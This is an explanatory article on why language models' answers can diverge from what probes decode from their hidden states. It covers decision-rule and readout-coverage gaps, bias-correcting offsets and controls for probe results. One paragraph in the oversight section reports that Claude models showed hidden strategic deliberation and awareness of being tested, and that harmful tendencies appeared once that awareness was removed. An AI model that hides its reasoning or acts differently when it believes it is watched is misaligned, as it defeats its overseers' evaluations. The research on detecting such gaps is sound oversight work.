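# Changing a model's readout or decoding so that its decisions match its internal representations

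## What a model represents and how a decision is read from it

A neural network answers a question by computing a series of internal vectors from the input and then converting the last one into a choice. The conversion can produce a wrong answer even when the vectors hold enough information for the correct one. Engineers can sometimes repair such an error by changing only the conversion. They can move a decision threshold, replace the final layer, take the answer from an earlier layer, or change the rule for picking words, stopping or declining to answer. These repairs take little computation compared with retraining because they leave most of the network unchanged, but they can only use information that the vectors already hold.

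### From input to answer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates that list layer by layer. The largest GPT-2 model keeps 1,600 numbers per position and has 48 layers. The model's representation of the input is the way these numbers encode information about it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models, describes the hidden state as a shared memory to which every layer adds. At the first layer, the hidden state encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, a single matrix multiplication is enough to predict the next token from it.

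That final matrix is the output head, which in a language model also goes by the name of unembedding matrix. It has one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. With h for the last hidden state and W for the head,

z = W h

gives one score per token. These scores are the logits. The logit of a token v is the dot product z_v = w_v · h: multiply each number in the token's row by the matching number in the hidden state, and add up the results. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities, p_v = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u). Adding the same constant to every logit changes none of these probabilities, as Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* points out, so only differences between logits matter. Finally the software picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the one with the highest logit, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen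 token joins the text and the whole computation runs again for the next one. An image classifier works in the same way, except that its head has one row per class and it runs once.

Now suppose that a question allows only YES or NO, and that the software compares only those two tokens. The outcome depends on a single number, the margin:

m = z_yes − z_no = (w_yes − w_no) · h

A positive margin gives YES and a negative one gives NO. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, state this as a formal proposition about forced-choice answers. A hidden state with thousands of numbers therefore affects the answer only through its component along one direction, w_yes − w_no. With more options, a few more directions matter. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, studied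 models that choose which of four emotions a recording expresses. Four scores have three independent differences, so three directions in the hidden state determine the relative scores. Information about the speaker's emotion can lie outside those directions, where it has no direct effect on which option scores highest.

A readout is any function that maps hidden states to an answer. A model comes with one readout, which includes its output head, but researchers can train others. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from frozen hidden states. In the notation of *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the model f maps an input x to an output, and the probe g maps f_l(x), the representation at layer l, to the property. If the probe succeeds on data it did not train on, the property is decodable by that kind of probe. Success does not show that the model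 relies on the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same warning.

The decision rule turns scores into one answer, for example by taking the highest score or by comparing a margin with a threshold. The decoding policy is the whole procedure that produces answers, including the decision rule, which scores count, how the software picks tokens, and when it stops or abstains. Villuri and colleagues found that this procedure affected how accurately an 8-billion-parameter model checked logical conclusions. The model was right 94.3% of the time when the software compared only the YES and NO logits, and 84.8% of the time when the model generated text freely. In free generation, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither word.

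### A toy model with three faults

In a simple example, a model's last hidden state has only two numbers, (e, 1). The first is evidence, with e = +1 when the right answer is YES and e = −1 when it is NO. The second is always 1, whatever the question. The head's weights for the margin, w_yes − w_no, are (a, b), so the margin is ae + b. The right answer is YES for half the questions.

| Hidden state | Head weights | Margin when YES is right | Margin when NO is right | Accuracy | Best accuracy with a new threshold | Best accuracy with a new head |
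|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (e, 1) | (1, 3) | 4 | 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| (e, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With weights (1, 3), both margins are positive, so the model always answers YES, even though the margin is higher when YES is right. Subtracting 3 from each margin makes them +1 and −1, which gives the correct answer every time. Peng and Nuchged use the term "decision-rule gap" for the accuracy a model loses when its answer scores contain the evidence but a poor rule turns them into a choice.

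With weights (0, 1) the output is again always YES, so an observer who saw only the answers could not tell this model from the previous one. But here the margin is 1 regardless of the evidence, so no threshold can separate the two kinds of question. A new head with weights (1, 0) fixes this because its margin is e. This is a readout-coverage gap, in which the answer scores expose only part of what a probe can decode from the hidden state.

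If e never reaches the hidden state, questions with different right answers produce identical states, so no function of the state can return different answers for them. The general law behind this is the data processing inequality, which Alain and Bengio (2016) cite in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. If Z depends on X only through Y, Z cannot carry more information about X than Y does. This limits everything computed only from that hidden state, but an earlier layer or another token position may still hold e, and a readout attached there could recover it.

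Real models show all three faults, usually in combination. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, 1,200 candidate conclusions to check against logical premises. Half were valid, and half contained one change that broke the inference. The model answered YES to all of them. Its margin was always positive but tended to be higher for valid conclusions, and fitting a single threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A probe on an intermediate layer reached 90%, so the misplaced threshold accounted for most of the lost accuracy and the readout for some of the rest.

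Peng and Nuchged found the opposite balance in Phi-4-MM, a model that accepts speech, on one set of emotional recordings. Its generated answers were right 27.9% of the time. The best linear rule they could fit to its four answer scores reached only 35.4%, while a linear probe on the full hidden state reached 72.2%. Villuri and colleagues provide an example of the missing-evidence case. They asked Qwen3-0.6B where an ant ends up after four to six moves on a grid, and neither the margin nor a probe separated true positions from false ones much better than chance.

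A failed probe is weaker evidence than the toy model suggests. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the raw bytes of its file. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can only use the photograph. Much of what deep networks do is rearrange information so that a simple classifier can use it, so a linear probe that finds nothing may have missed information that is present in a form it can't use.

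### Where a repair can act

The toy model has four places to intervene. The decision rule is the closest to the answer. Changing it requires only the answer scores. This change can correct a misplaced threshold or a constant bias toward one option, but it cannot add evidence missing from the scores.

One step back, an engineer can refit the head's weights on frozen features (hidden states from a network whose weights stay fixed), which is called last-layer retraining, or attach a readout to an earlier layer. Both require access to hidden states and usually some labelled examples. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clean demonstration that changing the head alone can change an answer. They took a hidden state from an early training checkpoint of Pythia-1B, a language model, after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The state favoured "is" under that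 checkpoint's head but the correct "are" under the head from the end of training.

Researchers can also steer a model, which means altering its hidden state while it runs. In the toy model with weights (0, 1), an edit that copied the evidence into the second position would turn (e, 1) into (e, e), and the old head would then give the margin e. Adding a fixed vector d to the last hidden state would not help, because it changes the margin by the same amount, (w_yes − w_no) · d, for every question. This is equivalent to shifting the threshold. Adding d earlier in the network is not equivalent, because later layers can respond to the same addition differently for different inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers reuse the directions found by probes as steering vectors.

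The last option is to retrain the weights that form the representation, either by updating all of them or by using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains only small additions to the weight matrices. If the evidence is missing from every layer and position, retraining is the only way to put it there, apart from changes such as improving the prompt or letting the model reason before it answers.

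Run-time editing is a borderline case because it leaves the weights fixed, as moving a threshold does, but changes the representation, as retraining does. Villuri and colleagues say an earlier method of this kind, which realigns parts of the hidden state on multiple-choice questions, works at "the representation level", and they contrast it with their own method, which repairs the threshold. A new threshold for one YES/NO question affects only that question, whereas an edit to a hidden state can affect everything the model computes from it.

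### Origins of the idea

Belinkov traces probing to two 2015 papers, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, which trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Alain and Bengio applied the idea to image networks the following year. Their probe at layer k is softmax(W h_k + b), which has its own weights and does not affect the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. The logit lens, introduced in 2020, needs no training. It applies the model's own output head to intermediate layers, as if the network had stopped there, and in GPT-2 it often produced a sensible guess at the next word well before the last layer. It works poorly on early layers, which need not represent information in the format the output head requires. The tuned lens trains a correction for each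 layer, and the more recent Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses the average effect of a layer's hidden state on present and later outputs.

Tools for examining a model's internals have led to reports that its internal representations and its output can disagree. Belinkov mentions one from 2017, in which a probe's performance did not match that of the original model. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose among them. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some types of error, including types where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. In a more extreme case from *Inside-Out* (2025), a model failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but a probe ranked that answer above every wrong one once the researchers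 added it to the candidates. Ranking a supplied answer is easier than producing it, so the result does not mean that a better decoding policy would have found the answer unaided. Villuri and colleagues dispute how hidden such knowledge is. They argue from their verification tests that most of it is already in the output logits, but that a badly placed threshold keeps it from showing in the model's decisions.

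### Why it matters for oversight

People who test AI systems rely heavily on outputs, such as benchmark scores and transcripts, which describe what a model emits under one readout and one decoding policy. By that standard, Qwen3-0.6B has no ability to check a logical conclusion, which is false. Oliver's Notes sensibly suggests that "the model knows X" is shorthand, and that a claim about capability should state whether it rests on the output or on an internal readout. The same problem affects claims about when a capability appeared. He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the head learned. When the head learned faster, the gap between what a probe could decode and what the model expressed closed sooner, with little effect on the final training loss. An evaluator who watches only the outputs of successive checkpoints may therefore record when the head caught up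 rather than when the capability first became decodable.

Some of what a model represents but leaves out of its output is directly relevant to safety. In the study of Claude models, researchers used the Jacobian lens and found signs of strategic deliberation and of the model recognizing that it was being tested, neither of which appeared in the text. When they removed the representations linked to that recognition, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies it had not shown before.

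Mismatches between a model's outputs and its internal representations can have causes other than concealment. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compared the factual assertions of language models with probes on their hidden states, and attributed most disagreements to different prediction pathways and only a few to deception. The paper acknowledges that later models may behave differently. In the logic test of Villuri and colleagues, the mismatch came from a strong bias towards YES, which the 0.6-billion-parameter model already had before any training on human preferences.

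Probes can mislead an overseer too. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) examined Qwen3.5-4B as it worked through puzzles in writing, at the point just before it first named a wrong candidate. One probe could predict the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained to predict the final answer from the same hidden states, was right 22.1% of the time, close to chance. An overseer using the first probe could therefore mistake the word the model was about to write for its decision. In Qwen3-8B, tested on exam questions with a different probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the candidate about to appear. Han and colleagues could not determine which difference between the two experiments caused the reversal.

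## Locating where the answer is lost

To choose a repair, an engineer needs to know where the model loses the right answer. Peng and Nuchged developed a procedure for finding this point by comparing four accuracies on the same questions, all measured at the token where the model gives its answer.

### Four accuracies at one token

The procedure suits multiple-choice questions in which a single token, such as the letter A, stands for each option. (Longer answers add another possible loss, because the software has to combine the scores of several tokens.) As the model answers, the software saves the last hidden state, the logits of the options and the token that the model emits. These records yield four accuracies:

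- A_gen is the accuracy of the emitted answer. The model can pick any token in its vocabulary, and a response in the wrong format counts as an error.
- A_opt is the accuracy of the option with the highest logit, ignoring all other tokens.
- A_aff is the accuracy of an affine rule on the option logits, meaning a rule that multiplies its inputs by fitted weights and adds fitted constants.
- A_state is the accuracy of a linear probe on the full hidden state.

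With four options, the affine rule receives the three independent differences between the logits, c = (z₁ − z₄, z₂ − z₄, z₃ − z₄). It computes U c + b, which gives each option a new score, and picks the highest. Labelled examples determine the weights U and the constants b, and other examples test them. The constants can cancel a bias toward one option, while the weights can rescale or recombine the differences. The probe works the same way but takes the hidden state h in place of c. The distance between what the model emits and what the probe decodes then splits into three parts:

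A_state − A_gen = (A_opt − A_gen) + (A_aff − A_opt) + (A_state − A_aff)

The sum is exact because A_opt and A_aff cancel. For the toy model with the misplaced threshold, the four accuracies are 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%, so the whole gap lies between the best-scoring option and the affine rule. For the toy model whose head ignores the evidence, they are 50%, 50%, 50% and 100%, so the gap lies between the affine rule and the probe.

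The endpoint gap is A_opt − A_gen. It is positive when the model ranks the right option above the other listed options but outputs something else, such as a refusal. In Villuri and colleagues' YES/NO test, the gap was 9.5 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model. Restricting the output to the listed options or comparing their logits directly can recover this loss.

The decision-rule gap is A_aff − A_opt, and a better rule on the existing scores can recover it. Often the rule only needs to add a separate constant to each option's score. But if a model's scores rank the answers backwards, adding constants is not enough, and the rule needs a negative weight.

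The remaining difference, A_state − A_aff, is the readout-coverage gap. Closing it requires a new readout, or training that moves the evidence into directions the head already reads.

All of this assumes that the software reads the tokens the model answers with. Peng and Nuchged found that one of their models, Audio-Flamingo-3, always answered with a token that joins an opening parenthesis to the letter, so an analysis of the bare letters would have scored tokens the model never emits. A space can also matter. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), every model scored higher on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, when the researchers read the token that combines the letter with the space before it, although the gain was not statistically significant for two models.

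First-token scores can also be a poor guide to the answer a model writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) found a severe mismatch between the two in models trained to follow instructions. Even when the endpoint gap is near zero, it is worth comparing the answers question by question, because two procedures can reach the same accuracy while getting different questions right.

### Where speech models lose the emotion

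Peng and Nuchged applied the procedure to five models that accept speech: Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2-Audio, Audio-Flamingo-3, Kimi-Audio and Phi-4-MM. Each model had to classify a speaker's voice as happy, sad, angry or neutral. The recordings were acted speech, with 4,900 clips by 91 speakers from CREMA-D and 10,073 clips by 10 speakers from VESUS. Four versions of the prompt moved each emotion through the answer positions A to D, so that a preference for a letter would not be mistaken for a preference for an emotion.

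The researchers fitted the affine rule and the probe five times, each time training on some of the speakers and testing on the others. A probe that had learned only how particular people sound when angry would have done badly on this test.

Averaged over the ten combinations of model and collection, the emitted answers were right 47.4% of the time and the probes 75.2%. The endpoint gap was effectively zero throughout. The decision-rule gap and the readout-coverage gap were positive in all ten, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. On average, the decision rule accounted for about 10 of the 28 percentage points between the probes and the emitted answers, and the readout for 18, but the split varied a lot, as these four combinations show.

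| Model and recordings | Emitted answer | Affine rule on option logits | Probe on hidden state | Decision-rule gap | Readout-coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, CREMA-D | 70.25% | 89.95% | 95.94% | 19.70 | 5.99 |
| Qwen2-Audio, VESUS | 36.77% | 43.58% | 60.29% | 6.81 | 16.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, CREMA-D | 52.65% | 73.32% | 87.14% | 20.67 | 13.82 |
| Phi-4-MM, CREMA-D | 27.93% | 35.44% | 72.23% | 7.51 | 36.79 |

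Qwen2-Audio scores 25.69 points below its probe on CREMA-D, and the decision rule accounts for 19.70 of those points (77%). Its option scores hold most of the evidence, so an engineer should start with the decision rule. Phi-4-MM scores 44.30 points below its probe on the same recordings, but the decision rule accounts for only 17% of that gap, so most of the repair has to happen at the readout.

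A diagnosis for one task should not be carried over to another, even for the same model. On VESUS, for example, Qwen2-Audio loses more at the readout than at the decision rule. The gaps are also totals over many clips, so they can't be used to attribute each individual error to one cause.

The probe has an advantage over the affine rule because it uses thousands of numbers rather than three. Peng and Nuchged therefore treat the readout-coverage gap as a difference in performance, not as a pure measure of what the head misses. In one check, they replaced the affine rule with a small neural network that used the same three differences, and it still did worse than the probe in all ten combinations. In another, they tuned the probe and the affine rule the same way, which changed the gap by at most 1.6 points.

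They also compared sets of three directions at a layer shortly before the output. For Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D, a decoder limited to the three directions that separate the option scores reached 34.2% on new speakers, barely more than the 32.0% from three random directions. Three directions chosen from outside the readout reached 66.8%. The researchers used emotion labels to choose those directions, so the comparison does not rank the two sets fairly, but it does show that there is evidence of emotion in directions that cannot directly affect the option scores.

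Some of that evidence may be simple acoustic cues. On CREMA-D, loudness alone separates angry clips from sad ones almost perfectly. When Peng and Nuchged equalized the loudness of every clip, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points. They then removed from the hidden states whatever a flexible model could predict from twenty measured properties of the sound, including pitch and voice quality. Accuracy stayed above the 25% chance level in every case, but for Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D it fell from 66.8% to 34.7%. Much of what that decoder used was therefore at least correlated with these properties.

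### A correction that needs no labels

If a decision-rule gap comes from a fixed preference for some options, removing the preference should improve the answers. Peng and Nuchged tested this with a method that needs recordings but no emotion labels. For each option k they averaged the model's probability over all the clips, which gives p̂_k, and then computed an offset:

b_k = −log p̂_k + ¼ Σ_j log p̂_j

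Suppose a model gives option A an average probability of 55% and each of the other three options 15%. The offset is then about −0.97 for A and about +0.32 for each of the others. The software adds these offsets to the option logits at the first answer token, and the model then generates as usual. A model with no overall preference gets offsets of zero.

The correction improved the emitted answers in all ten combinations, by 0.98 to 13.92 points, or 27% to 87% of the decision-rule gap. Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D rose from 70.3% to 81.8%, which recovered 58% of its gap. For Phi-4-MM on CREMA-D, the correction changed 35% of the answers but raised accuracy by only 4 points, to 31.9%. Removing the bias mostly replaced one wrong answer with another, as expected when the scores contain little evidence.

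The researchers recorded the accuracy they expected from each correction before generating the new answers, and in five combinations the measured accuracy matched the prediction exactly. The correction did almost no damage to the format of the answers.

The formula assumes that any uneven use of the options is bias, which is reasonable here because the four emotions were about equally common. In a set where most speakers really were angry, it would push the model away from correct answers. It also needs a batch of recordings from the target domain, so it cannot correct a single clip. Peng and Nuchged suggest that the unrecovered part of the gap comes from errors that vary with the emotion or the clip, which a fixed offset can't correct.

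### Whether decodable evidence affects the answer

To test whether the model's answers depend on the emotion that a probe can decode, Peng and Nuchged paired clips in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions. They replaced part of one clip's hidden state, h_r, with the corresponding part of the other's, h_d, and let the model continue:

h_new = h_r + P_S (h_d − h_r)

Here P_S is a projection that keeps only the component lying in a chosen set of directions S. The researchers compared three choices of S: the four directions the head uses to score the options, four directions outside the readout from which a probe could decode emotion, and four random directions.

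In Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, replacing the component that the head reads changed 33.5% of the answers. Replacing the decodable component outside the readout changed 2.1%, though the edit was more than twice as large. Replacing components along random directions changed almost none. Across all ten combinations, replacing the decodable component outside the readout never changed more than about 2% of answers beyond the random baseline, and it detectably moved answers toward the other clip's emotion in only one combination.

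In the last hidden state, a change outside the readout directions could not have affected the relative scores, so the researchers intervened one to four layers earlier, where the remaining layers could have moved the information into those directions. These layers could respond to other changes, since replacing the entire state changed 62.8% of the answers in the same Qwen2-Audio test.

The outside directions had a little more effect at an earlier layer. At layer 20 of Qwen2-Audio's 32 layers, they moved answers toward the other emotion about as often as the readout directions did, though both effects were below 1.5 points. By the last layer tested, the effect of the readout directions had grown to 50 points, while that of the outside directions had fallen to 0.6. Peng and Nuchged suggest that the later layers move the information that matters for the answer into the readout directions, and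 that information left outside them loses its influence. They observed this pattern in only one combination.

Peng and Nuchged propose closing the readout-coverage gap with a trained adapter between hidden state and answer, fine-tuning of the output mapping, or extra training that aligns emotional cues with the option scores, but they tested none of these. Their results also come from acted English speech, and four of the five models build on language models from the Qwen family.

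### A reading through the model's own head

A rule fitted to the option scores is one way to measure what lies between a model's behaviour and a probe of its representations. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) instead used the logit lens, which reads each layer through the model's own output head. They studied the grammatical distinction between object control and subject control. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves, which is object control. In "John promised Mary to leave", it is John, which is subject control. A model that always picked the nearest noun would get the first sentence right and the second wrong.

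They wrote 48 sentences, split evenly between the two types and among English, Chinese and German. To measure behaviour, they compared the probabilities a model gave the two candidates, both in a direct question and in a choice between paraphrases. The other two levels are the head's best accuracy and a linear probe's best accuracy, each taken across all layers.

| Model | Behaviour | Model's own head, best layer | Probe, best layer |
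|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 59.4% | 70.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 51.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 57.3% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 51.0% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-4 E4B base | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 46.9% | 58.3% | 66.7% |

In every model, the probe does at least as well as the head, and the head does at least as well as the model's behaviour. But the head and the probe are each scored at their best layer, which inflates their results, and the test has only 48 sentences. The base version of Gemma-4 reaches 60.4%, or 29 sentences, and coin flips would do at least that well about one time in ten. Its results are close to a case where nothing is decodable.

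The gap was most striking in subject control. When asked directly who leaves, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct chose correctly in 25% of these sentences, below the 50% expected from guessing, while a probe reached 90%. In the paraphrase task, the larger Qwen3-14B Instruct scored 95.8% on object control but only 58.3% on subject control, where the probe scored 100%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models represent the grammar but default to the nearest noun when they answer.

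Two of their own checks weaken that conclusion. When they tested probes on verbs absent from the probes' training data, accuracy on subject control in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct fell from 90% to 47%. All six smaller models failed this test. Their probes had apparently learned which verbs go with which answer, so the 65-point gap is weak evidence that the model represents a grammatical relation it doesn't use. Only the 14B model passed, with 97% accuracy on new verbs.

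Yet the 14B model also did much better when the question was asked differently, reaching 94% to 96% on subject control in variants that averaged over both orders of the candidates. So in the one model whose probe is trustworthy, much of the loss depends on how the researchers posed and scored the question. They rule out option order as an explanation by citing the small model, which stayed near chance. Another problem for the nearest-noun account is that, on direct questions, the base version of the small model did better on subject control (70.8%) than on object control (37.5%).

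The three levels also separate causes less cleanly than the procedure for speech models. At 14B, behaviour and the head's reading both score 79.2% while the probe reaches 100%, which places the loss between the hidden states and the head. But Lu and colleagues compared the head's raw scores without fitting a threshold, so a constant bias toward one candidate would look the same as a failure to decode the answer. The probe also reads hidden states at the positions of the names and the verb, not at the token where the answer appears.

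Their interventions also suggest where the output picks up the information. For sentences a model had got wrong, they replaced the hidden states at one layer with those from a donor sentence, comparing donors the model had answered correctly with donors it had answered wrongly. In the two base models, correct donors helped most at or near the layer where the probe worked best. In the two instruction-tuned models, they helped most about ten layers later, though in the 14B model the effect was small and fairly flat over several layers. As with emotion in speech, the direction the probe reads did not control the answer. Adding it to the hidden state changed none of the 18 wrong answers on subject control in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, at any strength they tried.

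### Losses before the final state

The measurements at the answer token cannot locate a loss that happens earlier, so researchers attach probes along the whole path from input to answer. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) did this for video question-answering models that fail to report which way an object moved. A probe recovered the direction with 99.8% accuracy from the output of the vision encoder, the network that processes the images. Accuracy was still 96.5% after the projector, which converts the encoder's output for the language model. The failure therefore arises inside the language model or at its output, and a better vision encoder would not fix it.

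*Sophon* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about where objects lie in an image. Probes on several vision encoders reached 83% to 85% accuracy, and left and right could still be decoded inside the language model at the answer position. Fine-tuning could remove the failure but barely changed what probes could read from the encoder, so it must have acted after the encoder.

The correct answer is sometimes strongest in a model's middle layers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen models on altered pictures in which the correct count differs from the familiar one. When a model gave the familiar count, the researchers looked for a middle layer whose probe was reliable and put more than half its probability on the correct count. They found one in 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Later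 layers then increasingly favoured the familiar count, so an earlier layer is a plausible place to read the answer from.

In other cases probes find almost no trace of the answer. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, compressed a small Qwen model by restricting the weights in its main layers to three values. The compressed model answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions in MMLU, much as the earlier model answered YES to everything. But a probe on its final layer got only 26.7% right, against 25% for guessing, while the same kind of probe reached 43.8% on the original model. The compression, or the short retraining that went with it, had apparently destroyed the knowledge, so moving the threshold would have spread the answers over four letters without making them more accurate.

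A failed probe does not prove that the hidden state lacks the answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf that covered 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector to the hidden state steered the output even though the logit lens, a tuned lens and a two-layer probe had all failed to decode the answer. It makes sense to try other layers, other token positions and a nonlinear probe before retraining the model.

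### From measured pattern to repair

More than one of these patterns can occur in the same model, in which case the cheaper repair is usually worth trying first.

| Measured pattern | Likely location of the loss | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The best-scoring option beats the emitted answer | Output format or token choice | Restrict the output to the options, or compare their logits directly |
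| An affine rule on the option logits beats the best-scoring option | Decision rule | Add an offset to each option; refit the weights if offsets fail |
| A probe on the final hidden state beats the affine rule | Output head | Fit a new head on frozen features, or fine-tune the output mapping |
| A probe succeeds at an earlier layer or another position but not on the final state | Later layers, or transfer between positions | Read the answer from where it is decodable, edit the hidden state, or retrain the later layers |
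| No probe beats chance at any layer or position | Probably the representation itself | Improve the prompt, allow written reasoning, or retrain; a new threshold or head is unlikely to help |

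## Checking that a probe result is real

Most of the evidence that a model's decisions don't match its internal representations comes from probes, and a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model. A probe with enough capacity can learn the task from its training labels. It can also rely on surface cues in the text, and researchers can inflate its score by how they label answers or choose layers. An engineer who builds a new readout on such a result may find that it fails on new questions, or that a simple text classifier would have worked just as well.

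### Knowledge relative to an observer

Shannon's information theory ignores how hard it is to extract information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted messages. By the standard measure, an encrypted message is as informative about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is close to useless. They therefore define usable information relative to a set V of predictors that an observer is able to use:

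I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log p(correct label) that any predictor in V can reach with X as input, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest it can reach without X. If both answers to a YES/NO question are equally likely, the best predictor without any input scores 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the right answer a probability of 90%, it scores 0.15 bits, so the hidden state holds 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits of information that a linear probe can use. If the model always answers YES, its output holds no usable information about the right answer.

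Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does, which is why linear probes often do better on later layers.

Villuri and colleagues define a model as knowing whether a conclusion is valid, at a given layer, to the degree that a linear observer can predict the conclusion's validity from the hidden state. The model expresses that knowledge to the degree that its answer predicts validity. Under this definition, what a model knows depends on the readout. Qwen3-0.6B knows which conclusions are valid if the observer is a linear probe or can see the margin, but not if the observer sees only its answers.

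The definition is broad enough to count a model as knowing an answer even when its hidden state does little more than record the question's words. If the wording gives the answer away, a linear observer may be able to predict the answer from that state.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for whether a probe has learned the task itself. Their probes read the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, and gave each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

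| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo because that probe could memorize almost any set of tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognize there.

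*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are best solved by pure memorization, unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored lowest on selectivity, but the paper's other tests gave the opposite result. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the representation doesn't help a probe learn random labels, when a representation that clearly identifies each word does help. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which penalizes memorization.

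Random labels are most useful when researchers attach them to something that recurs in the data, such as a word, a template or a position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed this second control.

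### Separate groups and blind choices

If similar examples appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can succeed by remembering them. Villuri and colleagues had 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 topics. They trained each probe on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one, with one such split, or fold, for each structure. The right group to hold out depends on the likely shortcut. That means holding out speakers for emotional recordings, and verbs for the grammar probes of Lu and colleagues.

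Researchers often probe every layer and report the best score, which can inflate the result. Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which holds any evidence about the answer, and the test has 100 YES/NO questions. Each probe would score about 50%, give or take 5 points. If their errors were independent, the best of the 32 would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, but it can still make a null result look like a finding. Choosing the layer inside each fold, using only the training data, avoids this. When Villuri and colleagues chose layers this way for Qwen3-0.6B, layer 18 was selected in all 30 folds and the score changed by no more than 0.001, so layer choice had not inflated their result.

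The choice of prompt can also determine the result. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a common measure of whether a model represents being tested. Researchers subtract the average hidden state on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce an evaluation, then check how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Noël tried 36 pairs of wordings on four sizes of Qwen2.5. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording, and differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Comparing models therefore requires many prompts, and adding test questions for a single prompt would barely help.

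### Baselines that see only the text

A hidden state carries information about the text that produced it, so the natural comparison for a probe is a classifier that gets only the text. Mendi and Bent (2026) used one in *Why2Speak*, a study of when an assistant should join a group conversation. Qwen3-8B read the conversation so far, reasoned in writing, and then chose to speak or stay silent. Mendi and Bent wanted to know whether the decision was already present before the reasoning began.

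Only about 13% of moments called for speaking, so a probe that always predicted silence would have been about 87% accurate. Mendi and Bent therefore used AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many of the silent examples came from ordinary dialogue, while the speaking examples came from reconstructed scenarios. A probe could have scored well by telling the two sources apart without detecting any decision, so they repeated the analysis within single types of scenario.

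With these controls, a probe on the hidden state before reasoning reached 0.664, and a classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt reached 0.631. The difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty of either figure, so the words of the prompt could account for most of the apparent early decision. Mendi and Bent also trained probes on shuffled labels to measure how well a probe scores when there is no real signal. On a question with five possible answers, these probes scored about 29%, well above the 20% expected from guessing.
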